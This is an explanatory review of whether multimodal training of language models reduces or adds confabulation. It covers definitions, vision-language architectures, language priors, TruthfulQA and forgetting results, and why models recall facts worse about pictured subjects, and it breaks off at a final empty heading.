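# Does multimodal training reduce confabulation or add new forms of it?

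## What confabulation means for models that see and hear

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. Multimodal training adds images, sound, video or robot sensor readings to that text. The most common type of multimodal model is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Language models of every kind sometimes confabulate, meaning they produce fluent, unhedged statements that neither the input nor the facts support. Multimodal training might make confabulation rarer by supplying evidence that text alone lacks, but it might also add new forms, because a model that accepts photographs can misdescribe them.

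Most research papers use the term "hallucination" rather than "confabulation". In psychology, a hallucination is a perception-like experience with no outside stimulus, as Chen, Min and colleagues note in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025). Confabulation is a clinical term for the false accounts some patients give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) argues that this term fits language models better. The US standards agency, NIST, uses it for "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" and includes output that diverges from the prompt or other input.

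Two narrower technical senses conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the word for arbitrary errors, such as when a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib names the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve it for confident errors that no rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting corrects. The sotorasib error meets only the first definition. An experiment that records one answer per question cannot distinguish arbitrary errors from persistent ones, so NIST's broad sense is the practical one for comparing studies.

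Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. A published hallucination rate may therefore also include hedged answers, such as "I am not sure, but maybe a dog".

### False about the world, or unfaithful to the input

The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates factuality, which is agreement with world knowledge, from faithfulness, which is agreement with the source the model is given. Chen and colleagues apply this distinction to images. In their terms, a model that describes apples as peaches is unfaithful to the image, while one that mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids contradicts world knowledge. The categories overlap, since the Louvre error also misreads the image.

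A statement can be true and still be unfaithful to its source. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of machine-written summaries, gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that says "water is odorless" is then true but unfaithful. The same problem is harder to spot with pictures. Suppose a model is shown a black-and-white photograph of a ripe banana and asked what colour the banana is. The answer "yellow" is very probably true, but the model supplied it from what it had learned about bananas, because the photograph contains no colour. A test that checks only whether the answer is right gives it full marks. If the model is instead shown a colour photograph of a green banana, "yellow" is wrong, even though it is true of most bananas.

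A prior is the expectation a model has from training before it uses the current input. Researchers call a prior learned from text a language prior. Grounding means that an answer depends on the evidence in the input. The answer "yellow" for the grey photograph comes entirely from the prior, with no grounding in the image.

Formal definitions differ on whether that answer is an error. *OmniHallu* (2026) counts any claim that the input contradicts or does not support, which includes "yellow". Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, ask the evaluator to first specify a reference world that settles what is true, the part of it the model can observe, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false in that world. If the reference world is the grey photograph alone, the truth of "yellow" is unknown,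 so Liu and colleagues would not count it as a hallucination. Their scheme also explains the green banana, where the picture overrides general knowledge because the question is about this banana. Much of the apparent disagreement between hallucination scores comes from these choices, which benchmarks often leave unstated.

### How a picture reaches the language model

Most VLMs have three parts. An encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each patch of the image. A connector converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The backbone, a language model first trained on text alone, then processes the image and the question and writes the answer word by word. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a connector that is just a single linear layer. Models that take in sound can use the same design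 with an audio encoder.

Information can be lost between the encoder and the backbone. *Where to Connect?* (2026) points out that most systems pass on only one layer of the encoder's output, and so only one level of visual abstraction. Some connectors also compress that output. According to *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026), the connector in the early model Flamingo reduces an image or video of any size to 64 vectors, while the LLaVA models keep every patch. The backbone never receives the lost detail, so it has to rely on its prior for any answer that depends on it.

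*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar et al., 2025) sorts VLMs into three designs. In an adapter model, such as LLaVA, a connector joins an existing language model to an image encoder, and the image vectors sit in the same sequence as the words. In a cross-attention model, such as Flamingo, the sequence holds only words, and extra layers inside the language model let each word position draw on the encoder's output. A native model trains on images and text together from the beginning, rather than building on a finished text-only model. Native models may or may not have an image encoder. According to *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), the recent native model Kimi K3 has one, trained from scratch; other native models feed image patches in through a single layer.

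Attaching vision to a finished language model takes little compute, and *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) still called it the dominant approach. The drawback is that the two parts learned separately. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) notes that in the simplest recipe the encoder cannot adapt to the language task at all. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared three of these adapter-type models with three native ones. In the adapter-type models, the representation of the text changed in the early layers and that of the image only later. In the native models, image and text began to adjust to each other sooner. The six models also differ in their data and training, so design may not fully explain this difference.

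### Where the prior enters

Two probabilities make the idea of a prior precise. Write p(answer | question) for the probability of an answer given the question alone, and p(answer | image, question) for its probability once the image is there as well. The first is the prior. If the two are equal for every possible answer, the image has made no difference and the reply has no grounding in it. Probability theory also gives the way an ideal reasoner would get from one to the other:

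p(answer | image, question) ∝ p(answer | question) × p(image | answer, question)

The last term measures how well the image fits each answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior gives "yellow" 95% and "green" 5%, odds of 19 to 1. The photograph shows a green banana, but the signal left after the encoder and connector fits "green" only ten times better than "yellow". The odds fall to 1.9 to 1, so "yellow" is still the more likely answer. If the signal fit "green" a hundred times better, the probability of "green" would rise to about 84%. Trained networks do not carry out this exact calculation, but it shows that a strong prior and a blurred signal can yield a wrong answer without any fault in the reasoning. Such priors survive training because they are right about ordinary bananas.

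A grounded answer can still be false, because the evidence it depends on may be wrong. Huang (2026) gives a text example in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*. If a passage contains a wrong date, that date may be the word in the answer that loses the most probability when the passage is removed.

During training, multimodal models can rely largely on their language prior, because most of what they need to predict the text accompanying an image is evidently in the text itself. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained pairs of native models matched in architecture, text, data order and settings. One model in each pair received real images, while the other received a meaningless filler vector in place of every image patch. On the text that accompanied the images, the models without images had a prediction error only 3.35% higher at the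 smallest computing budget in the fitted range, and 8.09% higher at the largest. The gap widens with scale, so images help more in larger training runs.

The order of training also matters. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, trained five models on different amounts of text alone, from 0 to 800 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and then trained each on the same 200 billion tokens of mixed text and image data. The longer the text-only phase, the less the text positions attended to the image patches when the model captioned a picture. The study calls this "vision laziness" and attributes it to how easily a well-trained language model can solve visual problems with verbal shortcuts. That would give adapter models the stronger language prior. But attention is only indirect evidence, and the researchers did not count false statements.

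### Three comparisons

The evidence on confabulation rests on three kinds of comparison, and only one of them isolates the effect of training.

That one tests the same language model before and after multimodal training, on the same questions. This is easier with an adapter model, because its backbone usually exists as a separate text-only model. A native model has no earlier text-only version, so researchers have to train a text-only counterpart. Even then, multimodal training usually adds new text, such as captions and instructions, along with the pictures, and that text may cause any change in the results. The filler experiment avoids this problem. The paired models' prediction error on pure text differed by at most about 0.1%, and their average scores on 15 language benchmarks were close. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) likewise added vision to a finished language model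 and found text scores within a point of a text-only control.

None of this measures confabulation directly, and such scores can reveal little about it. In the earlier scaling study by Wu and colleagues, the largest model answered 56.1% of questions in the trivia test TriviaQA correctly after text-only training, and 57.5% to 57.9% after training that added image-text data. On a second test, NaturalQuestions, the text-only model's 22.7% was within the range of the multimodal models' scores. The differences are small enough to be noise, and both tests give a confident falsehood the same score as "I don't know".

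Another comparison tests the same trained model with and without the image, in effect estimating the difference between p(answer | question) and p(answer | image, question). If the answers hardly change, the model was not using the image, even if many of them were right. This shows how a trained model uses its input, but it cannot show whether multimodal training made the model more or less prone to confabulation, because that would require comparing it with a model trained differently. Results may also depend on whether the image is left out, replaced with a blank one or replaced with the wrong one. A model may treat a blank image as a strange picture, for example. When there is no image, the right response to a visual question is to point out that it is missing, but some models describe one anyway.

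The remaining comparison is between a question asked in words and the same question asked with a picture. A tester asks in which country the Perito Moreno Glacier lies, then shows a photograph of the glacier and asks in which country "the entity" lies. If the model recognises the glacier but gets the country wrong only when shown the photograph, it has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it from the picture. Venhoff and colleagues ran this test on 14 models and discarded cases in which the model had misidentified the subject. For the five native models, only the form of the question changed. For the other nine, they gave the written question to the text-only backbone and the picture to the VLM built on it, so a drop in accuracy could come from either the multimodal training or the form of the question.

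### Why expect less, and why expect more

Images could reduce confabulation by giving a model evidence when it answers. A text-only model asked about the banana on someone's table can only guess, but a photograph can provide the answer. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which visual context reduced violations of common sense in generated text. Training on images may also improve what a model learns about the world. In both studies by Wu and colleagues, it improved spatial reasoning on questions posed entirely in words; in the filler experiment, the gains lasted best in locating things, navigation and planning. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also found visual and language data complementary when models were trained on both from the start. If some confabulations come from a poor grasp of the physical world, training on images could remove one of their causes.

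The opposite case is that multimodal training adds new forms of confabulation because each new kind of input gives a model something else to misreport. For example, a model can misdescribe a photograph only if it accepts images. The second part of the argument is about incentives. Liu and colleagues summarise work by Kalai and others in which errors become confident assertions because later training grades answers as simply right or wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* gives a similar account, in which training rewards fluent answers over declining to answer.

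If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 20% chance of success earns 0.2 points on average and "I can't tell" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer loses λ points, guessing is better only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is one half for a penalty of one point. Images make the incentive to guess worse because the model's prior is so often correct about ordinary scenes. "Yellow" will earn the point for nearly every grey photograph of a ripe banana, but rewarding that answer also strengthens the habit of answering from the prior, which fails when the banana is green.

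Multimodal training can reduce some kinds of confabulation while adding others. A model might make fewer false statements about the world than the text-only model it was built on, but still report objects that are absent from a photograph, an error the text-only model could not make. Tests before and after multimodal training can show how it affects the errors that both models can make. Errors about pictures and sounds have no text-only baseline, so the useful measure for them is how often the multimodal model answers from its prior when the evidence is missing or contradicts it.

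## Truthfulness on text questions after training with images

The simplest way to test whether images make a language model more truthful is to train it on images and then question it in text alone. *Sight Beyond Text* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reported the first direct test of this kind. The test started with six small language models with 3 or 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Three of them, LLaMA, LLaMA2 and OpenLLaMA, had been trained only to predict text. The other three, Vicuna, LLaMA2-chat and OpenAlpaca, were versions of these that had also been trained to follow instructions.

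Tu and colleagues turned each one into a VLM with the LLaVA recipe. They first trained the connector alone on 595,000 captioned images, then trained the connector and backbone together on 80,000 visual instruction examples, made up of conversations about pictures, detailed descriptions and questions that require reasoning. In this second stage they used either full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the backbone's weights, or LoRA, a lighter method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Before testing, they removed the encoder and connector, which left an ordinary text model with altered weights.

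### What TruthfulQA measures

Their main test was TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans built to measure how much language models imitate human misconceptions. One of its 817 questions asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. A model trained on enough folklore may favour the answer that the seeds grow in your stomach.

In the version called mc2, the model writes nothing. Each question comes with several true and several false answers, and the score is the share of probability that the model gives to the true ones:

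mc2 = P(true answers) / [P(true answers) + P(false answers)]

If the true answers have a total probability of 0.04 and the false ones 0.06, the score is 40%. The mc1 version checks only whether the single correct answer on a list is the most probable. A third version compares the wording of the model's own answer with the reference answers. All three cover only part of confabulation because the false answers are popular mistakes. A model could score well and still invent a birthplace for an obscure poet.

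### Gains and losses

These are the mc2 scores, in per cent, that Tu and colleagues reported:

| Model | Before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 34.1 | 35.8 | – |
| Vicuna 7B | 47.0 | 35.8 | – |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 34.6 | 32.9 | 35.6 |
| OpenAlpaca 3B | 34.2 | 34.2 | 38.0 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 38.9 | 40.2 | 46.0 |
| LLaMA2-chat 7B | 44.6 | 41.0 | 44.6 |

The headline result was for LLaMA2 tuned with LoRA, which rose 7.1 points to 46.0%. That put it ahead of LLaMA2-chat, which Meta had tuned with over a million human annotations. At 46.0%, though, the model still gave more than half the probability to false answers. Of the ten tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and three got worse, and the average score fell by about 0.2 points.

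The largest change was Vicuna's fall of 11.2 points. Vicuna is LLaMA with further training on 125,000 conversations, and after full fine-tuning the two models had the same mc2 score and nearly the same scores on the other two versions. The visual tuning seems to have removed whatever truthfulness the training on conversations had added. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little for models that have already had instruction tuning. This is a serious limit because most chatbots have had it.

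Full fine-tuning also damaged other abilities. LLaMA lost 27.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and ended at 47.5%, where guessing gives 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it fell from 36.8% to 27.7%, where guessing gives 25%. Yet its mc2 score on TruthfulQA rose by 1.7 points, so a small gain in that score can come with a large loss of reading ability and knowledge. LoRA avoided most of this damage, with an average loss of 0.17% across five tests of general ability.

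### The same text without the pictures

Tu and colleagues also trained LLaMA2 models on the text of the 80,000 examples without the images, to find out what the images had contributed. These models did nearly as well as those trained with the images, which scored 2.5% higher on average across three model variants and three tests, one of which measured moral judgement rather than truthfulness.

A model that never received pictures cannot have become more truthful because of them, so most of the gain must come from the text, which taught LLaMA2 to answer questions carefully. Its original training had not done this. Another result in the same paper supports this explanation. The LLaMA2 model with the 7.1-point gain scored between 50% and 51% on a balanced set of yes/no questions about which objects a picture contains, which is about what guessing would score. The model that gained the most truthfulness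 had therefore learned very little about using images.

Tu and colleagues reply that the extra gain from images, though modest, was consistent across models, tuning methods and tests. That could reflect a small effect of perception. But in the control, the model learns to give definite answers about scenes it cannot see, which might make it less truthful, and the images may have helped only by preventing that. Tu and colleagues also argue that the text describes real pictures, so it carries visual information even when the pictures are removed. This is reasonable, but it implies that a model can get the benefit from text alone.

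A later result also counts against perception as the cause. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) retrained two VLMs with a method that favours training material where the image is informative. The models' visual grounding improved, but their TruthfulQA scores barely changed, from 45.86 to 46.01 for LLaVA-1.5 13B and from 46.53 to 46.42 for ShareGPT4V 7B.

### Forgetting after visual tuning

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a model is trained on something new. In *Locate-then-Merge*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) measured it in two stronger language models, using seven text benchmarks. After visual tuning, Llama3 8B's average score fell from 62.9% to 57.1%. Most of the damage was in reasoning. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, dropped from 75.6% to 55.2%. Mistral 7B lost only 1.5 points on average and gained 7.2 on a test of common sense.

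The gain in common sense may come from the visual data itself. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports similar improvements on some commonsense tasks, and finds that in 60% of the cases examined, the relevant knowledge could be shown in a picture. But neither paper's results separate the effect of the pictures from that of the accompanying text, as Tu and colleagues' control did.

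A model that becomes less accurate does not necessarily confabulate more, since its confidence could fall too. In one well-measured case, however, the less accurate model was also worse calibrated. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, gave LLaVA-1.5 7B and its backbone Vicuna the same multiple-choice questions in text. Accuracy was 53.9% for Vicuna and 39.8% for LLaVA. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.20 for Vicuna and 0.42 for LLaVA. If LLaVA was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 82%, roughly twice its accuracy. Two other ways of estimating confidence gave smaller errors for both models, but LLaVA's were still larger than Vicuna's.

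The lost knowledge may still be in the weights. The same researchers left LLaVA unchanged and added a small module that turns the question into stand-in image vectors. Accuracy rose to 62.2% and the calibration error fell to 0.04. But they had trained the module on 2,000 questions of the same kind, so some of the improvement may come from that training rather than from recovered knowledge.

The text that accompanies images can explain losses as well as gains. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch, some on an ordinary text corpus and some on only the text from a multimodal dataset. The standard model scored 75.2 on language with the ordinary corpus and 70.6 with the multimodal dataset's text. No model in this comparison was trained on images, so the change of text alone lowered the score by nearly five points.

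If the text is a large part of the problem, adding better text should help. Pikabea, Lacunza and colleagues (2025) tested this on a different kind of forgetting in *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization*. After visual tuning in English, their multilingual model answered only 2.7% of German captioning requests in German. Mixing about 315,000 text-only examples into the last three stages of training raised this to 88.7%. Adding the same examples only in the final stage raised it to 24.5%, so it matters that the text is included before the final stage too. The experiment measured the language of the answers, not whether they were true.

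In *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input*, Amariucai and Warstadt (2024) trained small models from scratch on up to 4 million images while also training them on text-only tasks. The images didn't harm the models' language performance or reliably improve it, but the study ran each condition only once, so it could have missed small effects.

Another remedy needs no further training. Yu and Ananiadou merged the weights of the tuned and original Llama3, keeping the changes in the neurons that visual tuning had altered most and shrinking the other changes. Their best version recovered most of the lost language ability, reaching 61.9%, and scored less than one point lower on visual tests.

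### Matched models in 2025 and 2026

Much of this forgetting comes from adding vision to a finished language model with a narrow set of examples. Training on text and images together from an early stage largely avoids it. The largest well-matched comparison is in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model that takes text, images, sound and video. Its developers trained a text-only and a multimodal model, each with 30 billion parameters, on the same text. The text-only model scored 81.24% on MMLU and the multimodal one 81.69%. The report presents such results as evidence that the different kinds of data strengthen each other, but a difference of under half a point is too small to support that. The result does suggest that a model can go through multimodal training without losing factual knowledge.

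Smaller experiments had similar results. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, models trained on 520 billion tokens of text predicted text about equally well with or without an equal amount of multimodal data, though the models with multimodal data did slightly worse on unusual text. But Wu and colleagues estimated that a native model needs 4.7% to 16.9% more total computing than a text-only one to predict text equally well, depending on how much multimodal data it is trained on.

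No comparison of this quality is known for a frontier model. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) compares a much stronger model, which scored 85.9% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), with a "text-only counterpart", which scored 86.8%. But the counterpart also appears to be natively multimodal, and if so, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of images. One obstacle is cost, which kept the Qwen3-Omni team from repeating its experiment at other model sizes.

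The most favourable evidence for visual training comes from questions about a supplied text. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven VLMs with their backbones. The models read descriptions of scenes and answered yes/no questions that used broader categories, such as a question about an animal when the description mentioned a dog. To get credit, a model also had to say no to four versions of the question that named something unrelated. Six of the seven VLMs beat their backbones. Yet when asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the VLM and its backbone did equally well in most pairs, so the VLMs had become better at applying what they knew about categories rather than learning more about them.

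This tests faithfulness to the description. Qin and colleagues checked that the VLMs had not memorised the answers, and found that most did little better than chance without the descriptions. But they did not train the backbones on the same visual question-and-answer text without pictures, so practice at answering questions about scenes could account for the improvement, as it could in Tu and colleagues' experiment.

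### The same facts as text, speech and printed words

Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal View Training*, report a larger benefit on text questions. They taught Qwen3-Omni 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, presenting each question as typed text, synthetic speech and an image of the printed words, always with the same written answer. They then tested the model on reworded questions in text. Recall, the share of the correct answer's wording that the model reproduced, was 57.5% after training with all three formats, compared with 42.3% after training with typed questions alone.

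Many of the errors in this experiment are confabulations. When asked for the occupations of one invented author's parents, a model trained on typed questions and paraphrases answered "hairdresser" and "lawyer". The model trained on all three forms correctly gave a doctor and an estate agent. On another question, the model trained on typed questions named an author's genre correctly and the model trained on all three forms got it wrong.

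Nothing in this method shows the model what anything looks like. The images contain only words, and the speech repeats them. The researchers' own explanation does not involve perception either. They treat the change that each form of a question makes to the model's weights as the sum of a content part, common to all forms, and a surface part tied to the wording or medium. The fraction of the improvement that carries over to a reworded question is then

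ν = 1 − (1 − ρ) / (1 + Π)

where ρ is the fraction of the typed question's surface part that survives rewording, and Π is a quantity that grows, or at least never shrinks, as more forms are added. In the simplest case, the surface parts are unrelated to each other and as large as the content part, and Π equals the number of forms. If nothing of the surface part survives (ρ = 0), one form gives ν = 1/2 and three give ν = 3/4. Adding forms pushes the model to learn what they have in common. A paraphrase can serve as one of these forms just as well as a recording.

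The results fit this reading. Adding one paraphrase of each typed question, without speech or images, raised recall to 54.6%, most of the way to 57.5%. Combining the paraphrases with speech and images raised it to 73.9%, so speech and images did add something beyond one paraphrase. However, the experiment did not test three or more typed versions of each question, and the methods did not all train for the same number of steps. Until someone runs that comparison, repetition in varied form is the simpler explanation.

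The experiments also showed that a model that has learned a fact only as text can fail to recall it when the same question appears in an image. In a separate task, Kulshreshtha and colleagues taught the model 1,000 altered facts through typed questions. It scored 95.2% when they typed the same questions again, but only 4.9% when they showed it the questions as images of printed text. Training on all three forms raised the score on images to 99.5%.

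## Recalling facts about things shown in pictures

A similar failure occurs with photographs. As in the Perito Moreno example, a model can recognise the subject of a picture but fail to recall a fact about it that it gives correctly when asked in text. Text-only tests of truthfulness cannot detect this failure.

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether models could recall facts about things shown in pictures, using 15,000 questions about images from Wikipedia. Each question asks for a fact without naming its subject, such as who invented the thing in the picture. The researchers gave a written version of the questions to the VLM's text-only backbone, or to the same model if it was natively multimodal. They tested each model until it had answered 1,000 questions about subjects it had recognised.

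Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the picture. These are some of the results, in per cent correct:

| Model | Type | Subject named in words | Subject shown in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30 | 19 |
| Pixtral-Large (124B) | Adapter | 68 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77 | 73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Native | 40 | 40 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Native | 46 | 46 |

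The four LLaVA models lost between 11 and 18 points, while no native model lost more than four. Each model answered its own set of 1,000 questions, so scores can be compared fairly only within a row. Gaps of two or three points, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash's fall from 66% to 63%, could be due to chance. The comparison for LLaVA-1.5 is also inexact because Venhoff and colleagues took its backbone to be Llama-2-chat, when it is actually built on Vicuna, a different fine-tuned version of Llama 2.

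These scores count wrong answers, and not every wrong answer is a confabulation. Some of the errors may be forced guesses, because the instructions demanded an answer of one to five words and offered no way to decline. The researchers also did not record how confident the models were.

### Lost knowledge or poor access

An adapter model may do worse than its backbone because visual training erased the fact or because the model has trouble recalling the fact from a picture. Asking the adapter model the same question twice, once with a picture and once with the subject named in text, helps to separate these causes.

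Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, had already done this for celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos. For subjects it could identify, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of questions correctly when the question gave the subject's name, and 27.6% when a picture replaced the name. The drop was smallest for Qwen2-VL, from 47.6% to 43.3%. Forgetting cannot explain the difference, since the weights were the same in both conditions. One common error was to answer a question about a relative with the subject's own name. For example, a model might answer "Robin Williams" when shown his photograph and asked for his spouse's name.

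Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found a larger gap in seven VLMs, including GPT-4V. When the question named the subject and came with a meaningless image, such as random pixels, the models were right 84.7% of the time on average. When they were given a real picture and no name, they were right 42.05% of the time. The researchers kept only questions that each model could answer when given both the name and the picture, which raises the first score. The result is therefore a good measure of how often pictures keep models from recalling facts they know, but a poor estimate of the gap on ordinary questions. The gap was largest in simple arithmetic. The models were almost always right when a sum was in text, but were right only 31.28% of the time when one of its digits appeared as an image, even though they had identified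 the digit correctly when asked.

Poor access to stored knowledge therefore accounts for much of the problem, though some models may also have lost knowledge. LLaVA-1.5-7B does worse than its backbone even on text-only questions.

Ashok and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict from LLaVA's internal vectors when it would fail in this way. The probes were over 92% accurate, so the model's internal state can be used to detect unreliable answers, even when nothing in the answer itself suggests a problem.

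### How recognition can come too late

Venhoff and colleagues explain the gap by the order of a language model's processing steps. For each word it writes, the model passes its vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Earlier research on text models found that much of the lookup of facts about a named subject happens in the MLPs of the early layers.

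Suppose a model is asked which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. When the name is in the text, the early layers combine its parts, and their MLPs add associated facts, including the link to Argentina, to the vectors at the name's positions. Later layers then pick out the country at the position where the answer will begin.

With a photograph, the backbone receives vectors for patches of ice, water and mountain. The weaker models combine these into a representation of "Perito Moreno Glacier" only in the middle layers, after the early MLPs that would have supplied "Argentina". The later layers still have to produce a country, and the scene would fit several. The model can name the glacier because that takes only recognition. To name the country, it has to recognize the glacier and then recall where it is, which is why researchers call this a two-hop problem.

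Venhoff and colleagues tested this explanation on three LLaVA models with large drops and two models with little or no drop, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first estimated which layers contributed most to correct answers. In the text-only models, these included early layers at the positions of the name and later layers at the end of the prompt. Gemma and Qwen showed the same pattern with pictures, but in the LLaVA models only the later layers contributed.

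Next, they trained a probe at every layer to tell which of 50 kinds of thing a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle to late ones. In Gemma and Qwen, the probes did well at every layer.

For the third experiment, the researchers took 100 questions per LLaVA model that the model had answered wrongly and its backbone had answered correctly. They ran the backbone with the name in words, saved the output of its early MLPs, and inserted that output into the VLM while it processed the picture. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when they inserted the same kind of output at random positions.

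This supports the claim that the output of the early layers is missing, but it leaves about two thirds of the gap unexplained. The saved output may already contain the answer, so inserting it could help no matter what caused the original error. The researchers also chose the range of layers that worked best, which favours their method.

Another result fits the explanation less well. In back-patching, researchers copy the picture's vectors from later layers, where the model has recognised the subject, into earlier ones. If late recognition were the whole problem, this should help a lot, but it recovered only 13%, slightly less than random insertion. Back-patching worked better in *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), where it closed about a third of the gap between text and images on average, but the tasks there also included counting, arithmetic and judging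 the mood of a scene.

Cohen and colleagues proposed instead that recognition uses up so many layers that too few remain for recalling the fact. They swapped one picture's internal vectors for another's partway through the computation. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, swaps made as late as about layer 20 of 32 still changed which subject the model named, so the model was still drawing on the picture at that depth. Both accounts attribute the failure to late recognition, but they differ on whether the model has missed the layers that hold the fact or has too few layers left in which to use it. The insertion experiment favours the first account.

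"Late" also needs some qualification. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors of image patches with the vectors that words have inside the model when they appear in sentences. Across 15 VLMs and all the layers studied, 68% of the image vectors had a meaningful match. Even at the input, they most resembled the vectors of words that had already passed through several layers. So the image vectors already carry meaning when they enter the backbone, though perhaps not in the form that its early MLPs are suited to. The matches are also often general, such as "clocks" for a patch of a clock tower, and recognising a clock is easier than identifying the tower.

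### The effect of training

Training seems to explain the difference between adapter and native models better than architecture does. Nikankin and colleagues describe Gemma-3-12B as an adapter design too, and it counts as native only because its language model was trained on images from the beginning. Qwen2.5-VL started from a finished text-only model, as LLaVA did, but then had multimodal training on more than 4 trillion tokens. Its 72B version scored slightly higher with pictures than its backbone did with names. Size alone does not prevent a drop, since Pixtral-Large has 124 billion parameters and still lost 12 points.

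Venhoff and colleagues therefore suggest that extensive multimodal training teaches a model to recognise things early enough to use the facts it already has. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training the same model on different amounts of data. Qwen2.5-VL differs from LLaVA in its encoder and backbone as well as its training, and any of these differences could contribute.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) offers some support from Gemma 3 4B, a smaller relative of Gemma-3-12B. The researchers took the model's internal vector for a word, such as "Jupiter", and generated an image that produced a similar vector. Some of these images were recognisable even when the researchers matched the vectors at the first layer, although only animals were reliably recognisable without a hint about the category.

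### Naming the subject first

If VLMs fail to recall facts because they identify the subject of a picture too late in their layers, writing the subject's name first should help. The written words "Perito Moreno Glacier" then pass through the early layers like any other name. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by prompting each VLM to describe the picture, identify the subject and summarise facts about it before answering.

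With only three or four sentences of reasoning, Pixtral-12B rose from 36% to 48%, above the 45% that its backbone reached with similar instructions. Pixtral-Large rose from 56% to 71%, one point behind its backbone, and GPT-4o matched its own text score of 79%. LLaVA-1.5-13B closed over half of its gap, but LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%, which the researchers attribute to less well-structured answers. Much longer reasoning can make a model attend less to the image.

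*VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) found the same benefit from words in newer models, using images of passages that contained the answer to a question. When Qwen3-VL-8B had demonstrably read the relevant text, it answered 55.7% of questions correctly from the image and 66.4% from its own transcript of the image. The gap was 3.6 points for GPT-6.1 and absent for Gemini 4. Models that reasoned before answering usually quoted the passage in their reasoning. When Shi removed every mention of the answer from that reasoning, the benefit disappeared. The study parallels the two-hop problem but does not replicate it, because the models had to use a supplied passage rather than recall a fact from training.

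Reasoning did not close the gap between named and pictured buildings in a test where the prompt contradicted what the model remembered. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models false statements, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, and asked them to answer using that text. Gemma-3-12B still answered with the remembered country in 2% of cases when the question named the building and in 83% when it showed the building instead. Most of the seven models also did this more often with pictures, but the size of the difference varied widely, and it was small for Gemma-3-27B.

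Paraselli and colleagues argue that when the text names the subject, the model detects the conflict early enough to suppress the remembered fact, but that it recognises a pictured subject too late to do this. Back-patching brought the models' answers close to those they gave for named subjects, which supports this account. In this artificial test, the remembered answer was the true one. In practice, people supply documents because a model's memory may be out of date, and the same tendency to rely on memory would then produce answers that contradict the document.

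The result for Gemma-3-12B seems to conflict with the probe results showing early recognition in the same model. This may be because the probes distinguished only 50 broad kinds of object, while Paraselli and colleagues used particular buildings, people and artworks.

### Recognition errors in newer models

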